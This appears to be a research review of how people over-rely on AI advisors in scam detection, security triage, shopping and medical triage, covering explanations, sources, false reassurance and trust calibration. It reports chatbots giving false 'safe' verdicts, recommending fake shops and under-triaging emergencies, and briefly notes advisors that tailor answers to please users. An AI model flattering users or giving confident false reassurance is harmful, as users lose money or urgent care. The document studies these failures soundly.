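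The first two columns of figures below show how often people agreed with Theta. The last two use those rates to estimate how often people's final answers would be right if the advisor were right 50% or 95% of the time.

| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers right, 50% accurate advisor | Final answers right, 95% accurate advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
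| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% | 65% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% | 75% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% | 71% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% | 77% |

An explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When a response had both an explanation and sources, the explanation cancelled most of the sources' protection against wrong answers.

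(People agreed with the bare wrong answers more often than with the bare right ones because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.)

By these estimates, sources alone work better than an explanation alone if the advisor is right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, the explanation works better because people's main error is then rejecting good advice, which a persuasive explanation makes less likely. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate advisor. It also counts all errors equally, though an advisor's rare mistakes may do the most harm.

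Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% said they would be likely to ask one, compared with 28% when it included an explanation. Follow-up questions are one of the easiest ways for a chatbot user to uncover a mistake.

A confident tone can have a similar effect. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied 58 people who used a chatbot to help identify phishing emails or network intrusions. Participants accepted confidently worded suggestions more readily, whether or not the suggestions were correct.

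Some of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the error. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so part of the difference may be due to the questions themselves. A model that wrote more consistent explanations for its wrong answers would not give people this clue.

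### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that explanations help people reject bad advice under some conditions. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being correct. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

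One study asked people to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so people could find the mistake by following it.

The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, but reduced it in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. When the AI instead gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers about as much as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information but was hard to check.

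The researchers then made the errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, highlighting the path made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough for the explanation to save much effort.

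A simple formula captures the main idea. Let *r* be the user's estimate of the chance that the verdict is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss that the user would then avoid, and *c* the cost of checking in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile when:

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an advisor calls a delivery text a scam, and the user would lose a $60 parcel if the text were real. The user thinks there is a 10% chance that the advisor is wrong, and a check would reveal the mistake 90% of the time. A check is then worth $5.40, enough to justify opening the courier's app, which takes perhaps 50 cents' worth of time, but not a long wait on the phone, which might take $8 worth. Now suppose the advisor adds an impressive paragraph about delivery fraud, and the user lowers their estimate of an error to 0.5%. The check is now worth only 27 cents to the user,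 so they don't open the app.

This explains why the two sets of experiments seem to conflict. Theta's explanations made its answers seem more likely to be right, which lowered *r*, but readers still had to look up the facts elsewhere. The links lowered *c*, and the highlighted path in the large mazes lowered it far more, because people had everything they needed for the check in front of them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reach much the same view in their research review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They also note that researchers seldom measure whether people checked an answer, and usually infer it from the final decision.

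Kim and colleagues have some direct evidence that people checked Theta's answers. Adding sources to a bare wrong answer raised the average time people spent on it from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and they may have taken the sources only as a sign of credibility. The links were also relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. If an advisor's links repeated its error, opening them would make the error more convincing.

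Phishing detectors can sometimes give explanations that are easy to check. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that identifies who an email claims to be from and looks up the domains that sender really uses. If the email came from a different domain and asks the reader to do something, the detector raises an alarm and shows the mismatch. A reader can compare the two addresses in seconds. The mismatch is also the detector's actual reason for the alarm, whereas a chatbot may write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached its verdict. But the method can't catch a scammer who has taken over a real company's account, because the address is then correct.

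### One message with three explanations

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of explanation can matter. A text that appears to come from a courier called Parcelway asks for a $2 customs fee and links to the domain "parcelway-fees", but the company's own site is "parcelway". The advisor judges that the text is probably a scam, and could present this judgment in several ways.

When an AI advisor warns that a text about a parcel is likely to be a scam but doesn't explain why, the user's decision depends on how much they trust the advisor and how badly they want the parcel.

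An AI advisor might argue persuasively that a text requesting a customs fee has the hallmarks of a sophisticated fraud, in which criminals use small fees and false urgency to steal card details. This may be true of the fraud in general, but real couriers also charge customs fees and set deadlines. The user learns something about scams and is more likely to obey the warning, but is no better able to tell whether this particular text is a scam.

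The AI advisor could give a reason the user can check, which is that the link leads to "parcelway-fees" instead of the company's own site. It could then suggest opening the Parcelway app, or typing the company's usual address into the browser, and entering the tracking number to see whether a fee is due.

| Explanation | If the text is a scam | If the text is real |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The user may delete it | The user may lose the parcel |
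| Persuasive reason | The user is more likely to delete it | The user is more likely to lose the parcel |
| Checkable reason | The user finds no fee and deletes it | The user finds the fee and pays it safely |

These outcomes are predictions from the experiments, since nobody has tested this message. The checkable reason leads to a good result in both cases because the user doesn't have to decide whether to believe the advisor. The user can find out whether the fee is real by looking up the tracking number in the courier's app, if the app lists unpaid fees. The mismatch between the domains isn't enough to tell, because a real courier might use a separate company to collect fees.

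Some reasons can be checked in principle but are hard to check in practice. The advisor might say that the domain "parcelway-fees" was registered nine days ago. This is strong evidence of a scam, but most people don't know how to look up a registration date, so they have to take it on trust, and for them the reason works as persuasion.

A user in a hurry may follow the advisor's verdict without checking the reason given for it. A reason the user could check then has no advantage over one that is only persuasive. The advisor can make skipping the check less likely by putting it right after the verdict and keeping it to one step.

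### Correct warnings with faulty reasons

Even when a warning is correct, the reason it gives may be wrong. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* checked 1,368 reasons PhishXplain gave for blocking real phishing sites and found 52 (about 4%) inaccurate. In *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025), experts judged 90% of a sample of model-written explanations of web pages correct and sufficient. Another 8% were vague or partly correct, and about 2% were wrong or contained invented details.

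Faulty reasons can be much more common when the scam unfolds over a conversation. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, wrote 300 synthetic conversations between someone looking for a home and a person offering one. Sixty were legitimate. The other 240 were scams, divided equally among four faults:

- The contact was not who they claimed to be, or had no authority to act for the company.
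- The contact might be a real agent but had no control over the property.
- There was too little independent evidence to confirm the offer.
- The contact and the property were real, but the payment or documents would go through an unauthorised channel.

Five language models read each conversation as it developed. At every step, they chose whether the user should continue, verify something, be warned or stop, and named the suspected fault. The table shows their results on the 240 scams. An intervention is any choice other than "continue", and the reason is the fault the model named when it first intervened.

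| Model | Interventions | Correct reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 | 195 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 133 | 82 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 | 107 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude intervened in 96% of the scams, but about one in six of its interventions gave the wrong reason. Nearly all of these errors occurred in the 60 conversations where the contact had no control over the property. Claude intervened in 51 of them but identified the fault in only 16. For the other three faults, it intervened every time and gave the wrong reason once.

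A correct warning that gives the wrong reason can lead the user to check the wrong thing and dismiss the warning. Suppose a real letting agent offers a flat they have no right to let, and the advisor warns that the agent may be an impostor. The user looks up the agent, finds that they are genuine and concludes that the warning was a false alarm. A warning that gave no reason might have been safer, because the user would have had nothing to disprove. Xu and colleagues tested only models, so it is unknown how often people would respond this way.

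Some models made the opposite error, naming the right fault without advising a protective step. GPT-4.1-mini, reading complete conversations, correctly identified 31 of the 60 contacts who lacked the identity or authority they claimed, yet it chose "continue" in every case. GPT-4o also named the right fault but chose "continue" in 38 of the 60 conversations with too little evidence. Some of GPT-4o's correct diagnoses may have been luck, since it also named a fault in all 60 legitimate conversations.

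Models had to choose from a short list of actions and faults, and the scammers' messages were fixed in advance. Newer models may do better. But the results show that a developer who counts only warnings would miss both problems, because Claude's 36 misdirected interventions would count as successes and GPT-4.1-mini's 31 correct diagnoses as failures to spot a scam.

An advisor can limit the harm from a wrong reason by recommending a check that doesn't depend on that reason. In the housing example, the user could call the letting company on a number from its official website and ask whether this agent is letting this flat and how to pay. A truthful answer would expose any of the four faults, even if the advisor had named the wrong one.

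## When the advisor wrongly says something is safe

False reassurance is a drop in a user's own caution caused by an advisor's wrong "safe" verdict or by the absence of a warning. Suppose someone gets a suspicious text asking for a delivery fee. They would have phoned the courier to check, but they pay because a chatbot labelled the text genuine, so they are worse off than if they had never asked. If they would have paid anyway, the chatbot failed to prevent the loss but didn't cause it. Researchers therefore have to measure false reassurance by comparing people who have an advisor with similar people who don't.

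### Explicit verdicts and silence

An explicit wrong verdict is easy to recognise afterwards. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes one from AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google shows with its search results. The only caveat, in small print at the bottom, was that AI responses may include mistakes. The writer already distrusted the feature and emailed Google's media contact, an option that most people who get such an email don't have. The contact confirmed that the suspect address had nothing to do with the company.

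The absence of a warning can reassure people too, even when the advisor hasn't checked anything. WhatsApp's Scam Alert checks only messages from people outside the user's contacts. If an attacker takes over a contact's account and asks for money, no warning appears. The recipient sees the same screen as if the feature had checked the message and found nothing wrong.

Browsers had a related problem with the padlock beside the web address. The padlock meant only that the connection was encrypted, but people took it as a sign that the site's owner was honest. A phishing page could display it as easily as a bank could. In 2023 Google's Chrome team wrote that nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections, and that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research had understood precisely what the padlock meant. Chrome replaced it that year with an icon that looks like a settings control. A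 chatbot that mentions a link's "secure connection" while assessing a message could cause the same confusion.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some items can make people less suspicious of the rest. In one experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect*, 1,568 people saw true and false news headlines and indicated which ones they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without one.

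If those two effects stayed the same regardless of how many headlines were labeled, warnings would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if at least about a third of those headlines had warnings. In practice, the rise would probably be smaller when labels were rare, because people would have less reason to think that anyone had checked the unlabeled headlines.

Readers are justified in believing a headline somewhat more when it has no warning, since it might have passed a check. But a missing warning is weak evidence when few headlines are checked. If 100 of 200 headlines are false and fact-checkers have labelled 20 of the false ones, 80 of the remaining 180 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is false has fallen only from 50% to 44%. A reader who assumes that the fact-checkers examined all 200 will trust the unlabelled headlines far too much. Pennycook and colleagues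 removed the ambiguity by also marking some true headlines as verified, and sharing of the unlabelled false ones fell to 26.9%, slightly below the rate without labels. An advisor could similarly show which messages it has not checked.

An admission of uncertainty can also reassure people. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 political headlines, some with fact checks written by GPT-3.5, a version of ChatGPT that is now very old. It identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. People who saw those uncertain answers were 9 percentage points more likely to believe the two headlines than people who saw no fact check.

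ChatGPT was also unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines, so 13 of the 15 headlines that drew an uncertain answer were true. Participants might have noticed this pattern and treated "unsure" as a good sign. Uncertain answers didn't significantly raise belief in the true headlines, which is evidence against this explanation, but two false headlines are too few to settle the question. The result is still a reason to be cautious about verdicts such as Scamwise's "Indeterminate", which are honest but may relieve a user who expected to read "scam".

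### Planted mistakes in the Microsoft trial

The clearest measurement of false reassurance comes from a study of professional security analysts. Bono recruited 167 analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each 25 emails to classify as malicious or not. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which experts had judged malicious. For each email, analysts could examine screenshots, the underlying text, a list of links and cleaned copies of any attachments.

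Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. The emails it had called malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59 people) saw the emails in that same order, but got no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

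The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes to see how analysts would respond to them. To create a wrong "not malicious" verdict, Bono paired a malicious email with a reason that would suit a similar harmless one. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the reason the agent had given for a real Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst got 25 emails, five with a "malicious" verdict and 20 with a "not malicious" verdict. One verdict in each group was wrong.

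The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Aware group agreed | Control group agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
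| Not malicious | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

About 26 of the 56 analysts (46%) who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the malicious email, compared with about 9 of the 52 (17%) who worked without the AI. Each analyst saw one such email. The 29-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Correct "not malicious" verdicts cut the share of harmless emails that analysts wrongly called malicious from 35% to 14%. But analysts' agreement with the verdict rose by 21 points when it was right and by 29 points when it was wrong, so there is no sign that they could tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

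"Malicious" verdicts had much less influence. Agreement was 6 points higher in the aware group than in the control group whether the verdict was right or wrong, and neither difference was statistically significant. The aware group also spent 53% more time on each malicious email. Bono concluded that analysts were not accepting these verdicts without scrutiny, which fits the evidence. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of 10 or even 20 points in the share of false alarms they accepted.

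The payment scheme gave analysts a good reason to accept "not malicious" verdicts. They earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, so calling an email malicious earned more on average only if the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. Bono had told the aware group that "not malicious" verdicts were correct about 95% of the time, which put that chance at about 5%. To justify disagreeing, an analyst would have needed evidence that raised it fourfold. Pay also depended on speed, which discouraged a long search for such evidence. Some of the over-reliance may therefore have been a sensible response to the incentives, although a successful phishing attack can cost an employer far more than four times as much as a false alarm.

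### The case for leaving cleared emails unread

In the actual product, analysts don't review the emails that the agent clears. Bono argues that this is the right policy because analysts tend to agree with clearances anyway, and reviewing the cleared emails takes time. Under this policy, analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain came from removing the cleared emails from the queue, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

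The 6.5-fold gain in threats found per minute assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the original 93 emails, but this is weak evidence that it is perfect, because only 11 of them were malicious. An agent that catches 80% of threats would catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples were close to 80%, and Bono designed the planted errors to match. With an agent of that accuracy, the gain falls to 5.0-fold. If, in addition, 20% of reported emails are malicious instead of 12%, it falls to 3.1-fold.

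Bono doesn't report how many threats analysts would catch if they read every email while seeing the agent's verdicts, but the percentages in the trial allow an estimate. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, starts with 100 malicious emails, of which the agent flags 80 and wrongly clears 20.

| Arrangement | Caught among the 80 flagged | Caught among the 20 cleared | Total caught |
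|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts work without the agent | 65.6 | 16.6 | 82 |
| Analysts see verdicts and read everything | 70.4 | 10.8 | 81 |
| Analysts see verdicts and read only flagged emails | 70.4 | 0 | 70 |

When analysts read every email, the verdicts barely change the total caught. They help analysts catch about five more of the flagged emails but lead them to miss about six more of the cleared ones. If nobody reads the cleared emails, the total caught drops to 70.

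Bono reports that analysts caught 70% of threats with the agent and 79% without it, slightly below the 82% we calculated for analysts without the agent. Adjusted for analysts' experience, the estimated loss was 4 points and not statistically significant. Bono took this to mean that the agent improved efficiency without reducing protection, but the trial was too small to show that. One of the trial's stated questions was whether the share caught with the agent would stay within about 3 points of the manual rate, and the estimate falls just outside that range.

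The claim that reviewing cleared emails has minimal benefit also looks too strong. When the advisor wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts still caught the threat 54% of the time, so reading every email finds 11 more of every 100 malicious emails than skipping the cleared ones.

The time it takes is a better argument for not reviewing the emails an agent clears. Out of 1,000 reported emails with 12% malicious, an agent that caught 80% of threats and was right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts would clear about 880, including about 24 malicious ones. Analysts in the aware group took about 1.8 minutes per harmless email (the paper labels its times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes). They would therefore need about 26 hours to read all 880 and would find 13 more threats, or one every two hours. Confirming a threat among the flagged emails takes four or five minutes.

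If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, two hours of review pays for itself when catching a threat prevents an average loss of more than about $120. The employee who reported the email is already suspicious and may be in little danger, but colleagues who received the same message may not suspect it.

If the agent were accurate enough, the policy would not cause analysts to miss more threats. Analysts catch 82% of threats alone and confirm 88% of the threats the agent flags, so the agent would need to flag about 93% of all threats for them to catch as many under the policy. With a perfect agent, they would catch 88%.

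The planted mistakes may also make human review look more effective than it is. Bono made them from emails that the agent had identified as malicious. An email that really fools the agent may be better disguised and fool more analysts too. If so, analysts who read the cleared emails would find fewer than 13 threats.

Analysts could also read some cleared emails without seeing the verdict. If they did as well as the control group, the total would rise to 87 of every 100. This would take at least as much time as an ordinary review, and it would work only if analysts couldn't guess which emails the agent had cleared, as they could if only flagged emails carried a label.

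### Shopping recommendations

A person who asks a chatbot where to buy shoes will probably take a recommendation to mean that the shop is safe, even if they didn't ask about safety. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, tested how often such recommendations are dangerous. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). It asked for online shops, alternative sellers and the brands' regional websites.

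About 9% of the answers contained a risky site. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Podqi then sorted those answers by how the chatbot had presented the site.

| Presentation of the risky site | Share of answers with a risky site |
|---|---|
| Recommended as a place to shop | 57% |
| Shown without comment | 34% |
| Accompanied by a warning | 9% |

About 5% of all answers in the test gave explicit false reassurance by recommending a risky site, and another 3% gave it implicitly by showing one without comment. ChatGPT did best at warning people, but it warned them in only 24% of its answers that contained a risky site.

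In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky addresses were especially common in answers about international delivery and regional sites, appearing in 16% of them. Some chatbots invented regional shops for brands that had none. Risky addresses were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones, whose customers may also find it harder to recognise the real address.

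Scammers can exploit a brand's collapse in the same way. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has an official website. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT recommended cloned versions of the old site to someone looking for the company's bags. A shopper who doesn't know about the closure has no reason to doubt the recommendation and can't check the address against a current official site.

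Podqi defined "risky" broadly, to include shops that impersonated brands, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a fraudster takes them over. The company sells protection against these problems, so it benefits from alarming results. It used prepared questions instead of real shopping sessions, and didn't measure how many people would have followed the links or lost money. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds of testing, both in September, so any single figure may soon be out of date.

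The test did not compare chatbots with ordinary web search, which can also lead people to fake shops. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, argues that chatbots are more worrying because they present their results as definitive answers and reveal little about how they reached them. This is plausible, but showing that it leads to more losses would require an experiment in which some people shop with a chatbot and others with a search engine.

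### Symptoms that need urgent care

Health chatbots give a kind of "safe" verdict when they say a symptom can wait. Researchers call this under-triage if the condition requires more urgent care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product shortly after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses. In 33 of the 64 responses about clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

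That figure covers only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In some of those responses, ChatGPT Health identified a sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 responses about better-known emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions.

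The researchers also found that ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in showing its crisis-line banner, which can appear when someone describes suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results, which did not reduce the danger. The banner appeared for only four of 14 other case descriptions. Someone who has seen it before could wrongly take its absence to mean that their situation is less serious.

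The 52% figure depends partly on how the researchers asked the questions. They made ChatGPT Health choose among four levels of urgency and didn't let it ask for more information. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same four emergency descriptions to six other models.

| Format | Emergency responses rated too low |
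|---|---|
| Original wording, choice of four levels | 17% |
| Patient's wording, choice of four levels | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50% |

All the free answers that counted as errors recommended care the same day, which the scoring placed in the "24 to 48 hours" category. Many free answers also told the patient to seek emergency care if a further check or symptom indicated an emergency. Such advice is safer than its score suggests if the patient does the check, but someone hoping for good news may remember only that they can wait. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results show that the measure is unstable but not that the product is safe.

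More recent results are better but still include serious errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 8% of the emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The researchers chose the questions as a stress test, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users get such advice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models generally recognised the cases that needed immediate care, and more often confused cases for routine appointments with cases for staying at home.

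These tests measure the chatbots' advice, and a patient's decision can differ from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants read a medical scenario and chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The chatbots, which are now old, chose correctly in 56% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario. People using the chatbots chose correctly in at most about 44% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources.

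Part of the problem was that people left out information needed to identify the condition, as happened in the first message of 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely. A chatbot can then give reassuring advice that fits the message but is wrong for the patient. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

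Participants tended to underestimate the urgency of their scenarios with or without a chatbot, so the experiment gives no evidence that chatbots made them more complacent than their usual sources did. A wrong "safe" verdict could do more harm to the security analysts' performance, because they caught 83% of the same threats when they worked without one.

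## How users learn how far to trust the advisor

Safety advice is much harder to judge afterwards than a weather forecast, which people can check against the next day's weather. Someone who deletes a text because a chatbot called it a scam will probably never find out whether it was one, so they learn almost nothing about how reliable the chatbot is.

### What users find out after a verdict

| Verdict and response | If the item was harmless | If the item was dangerous |
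|---|---|---|
| Warning, obeyed | Usually nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Warning, overridden | Nothing bad happens | A loss, perhaps weeks later |
| "Safe", followed | Nothing bad happens | A loss, perhaps weeks later |
| "Safe", but the user stays away | Usually nothing happens | Nothing happens |

A user who obeys a warning usually sees much the same result whether or not the danger was real, although ignoring a genuine delivery text might mean missing a parcel. A user who goes ahead can learn whether the advisor was right, but often late. A thief may not use a stolen password for months, and by then the victim may not connect the loss with a text that a chatbot had cleared.

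Delays like this slow learning and also distort it. Suppose a user overrides ten warnings, four of which were correct. One of the four leads to a loss that the user notices within a month, and the other three cause harm that the user discovers much later or never. Having seen only one loss so far, the user may conclude that 90% of the warnings were false alarms, when the true figure is 60%.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls an environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. In one of its examples, a manager who hires only people with high test scores never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, and so can't tell whether the test is turning away good workers. Similarly, someone who obeys every warning never sees what would have happened if they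 had ignored one, so they can't tell whether any of the warnings were unnecessary. More experience won't solve this, because those outcomes will always be missing.

Hogarth and colleagues also describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once hurt them and so never correct a bad first impression. A user who abandons an advisor after one embarrassing false alarm won't see the correct verdicts it would have given later.

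People would learn about rare errors slowly even with complete and immediate feedback. In the earlier base-rate example, one "safe" verdict in 180 was wrong when one item in ten was dangerous. Someone who gets one "safe" verdict a week would wait about three and a half years, on average, for the first wrong one.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

When people can't find out who was right, they can still notice how often an advisor agrees with them. This is a better guide than it sounds. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability *p*, the advisor is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. Then:

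P(they agree) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate advisor on 66% of questions, and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%, so the user can learn something about an advisor's accuracy from how often they agree. But a user who is only guessing will agree with any advisor, good or bad, half the time, which makes agreement least informative for the people who most need advice.

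Agreement between the user and the advisor can mislead the user about the advisor's accuracy when their errors aren't independent. If both look for spelling mistakes, they will agree that a well-written scam is genuine. An advisor that adjusts its answers to suit the user will also seem accurate, because the user will see it agree with them.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, with 360 people, on how people choose between advisors. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, or when historical events had happened. They got to know two computerised advisors and then chose which one to consult. Without feedback, people could partly tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, but they also favoured advisors who agreed with them. When one advisor was more accurate and the other more agreeable, people who had received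 feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while preferences varied widely among people who had received none.

### Conversations with a consistently wrong advisor

AI advisors can also argue for their answers, which might make it easier or harder for users to notice that an advisor is often wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered those five again.

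The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, which established the advisor's record, the helpful version was always right, the mixed version was right half the time, and the unhelpful version was always wrong. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the participant.

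| Experiment and type of advice | Helpful record | Mixed record | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
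| 4: AI conversation, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human conversation, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, which involved 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. Students who learned the right answer after each conversation became less willing to follow the unhelpful advisor, although it still persuaded 61% of them. Without that feedback, an advisor that had given four wrong answers was as persuasive as one that had given four right answers.

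The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made the final test harder for the advisor by using, as the fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The advisor always argued for the wrong answer to this question. With feedback, the helpful advisor persuaded students 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful advisor persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. That 10-point gap is not statistically significant, so the advisor's record had no detectable effect when students received no feedback.

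Every switch in the third experiment's final round was a mistake. Feedback protected students from the bad advisor, but it apparently made them more likely to follow the good advisor's first error, since 67% gave in with feedback and only 38% without it. Their trust was reasonable after four correct answers, but a good record reflects an advisor's average performance, and people can't use it to identify the case where the advisor fails. Feedback about a mostly accurate safety advisor could likewise improve people's decisions overall while making its rare mistakes more dangerous.

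Some students in the third experiment got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint gave the supposedly correct answer without reasons. Hints persuaded students 17% of the time overall, compared with 42% for conversations. Conversation makes advice more persuasive, including when the advice is wrong. When students got feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too, and on the study's main measure this benefit was not significantly different from the one for conversations. People can apparently learn how reliable advice is even when it comes without reasons.

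In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant who had the same instructions. All received feedback. Across the five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. A helpful record made a large difference to the AI's success on the final question but no significant difference to the human's. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisors often couldn't convincingly explain the correct answers they had to defend.

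The AI also started with an advantage. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, the AI won 83% of the time and human advisors won 50%. Reliance on the AI rose only modestly after correct advice and fell after errors, so Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in these systems "starts high and is lost rather than gained". If the same is true of safety advisors, a new, untested one will start with more trust than it has earned, and its users will seldom see the errors that would reduce that trust.

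Students sometimes recognised bad advice without becoming warier of the advisor. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet students who had resisted several false arguments were no harder to persuade in the final round. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

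*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail. People's stated beliefs may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting what people do. The last problem occurred in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students rated the unhelpful advisor's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice on the final question. A developer who measured only trust ratings would have thought the feedback had worked.

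The experiments used reasoning questions, with no reward for accuracy and nothing to lose. People may be more careful with their own money, and few commercial advisors are wrong five times in a row. All five conversations also took place in one session. But the feedback was immediate and unambiguous, far better than most users of a safety advisor will get.

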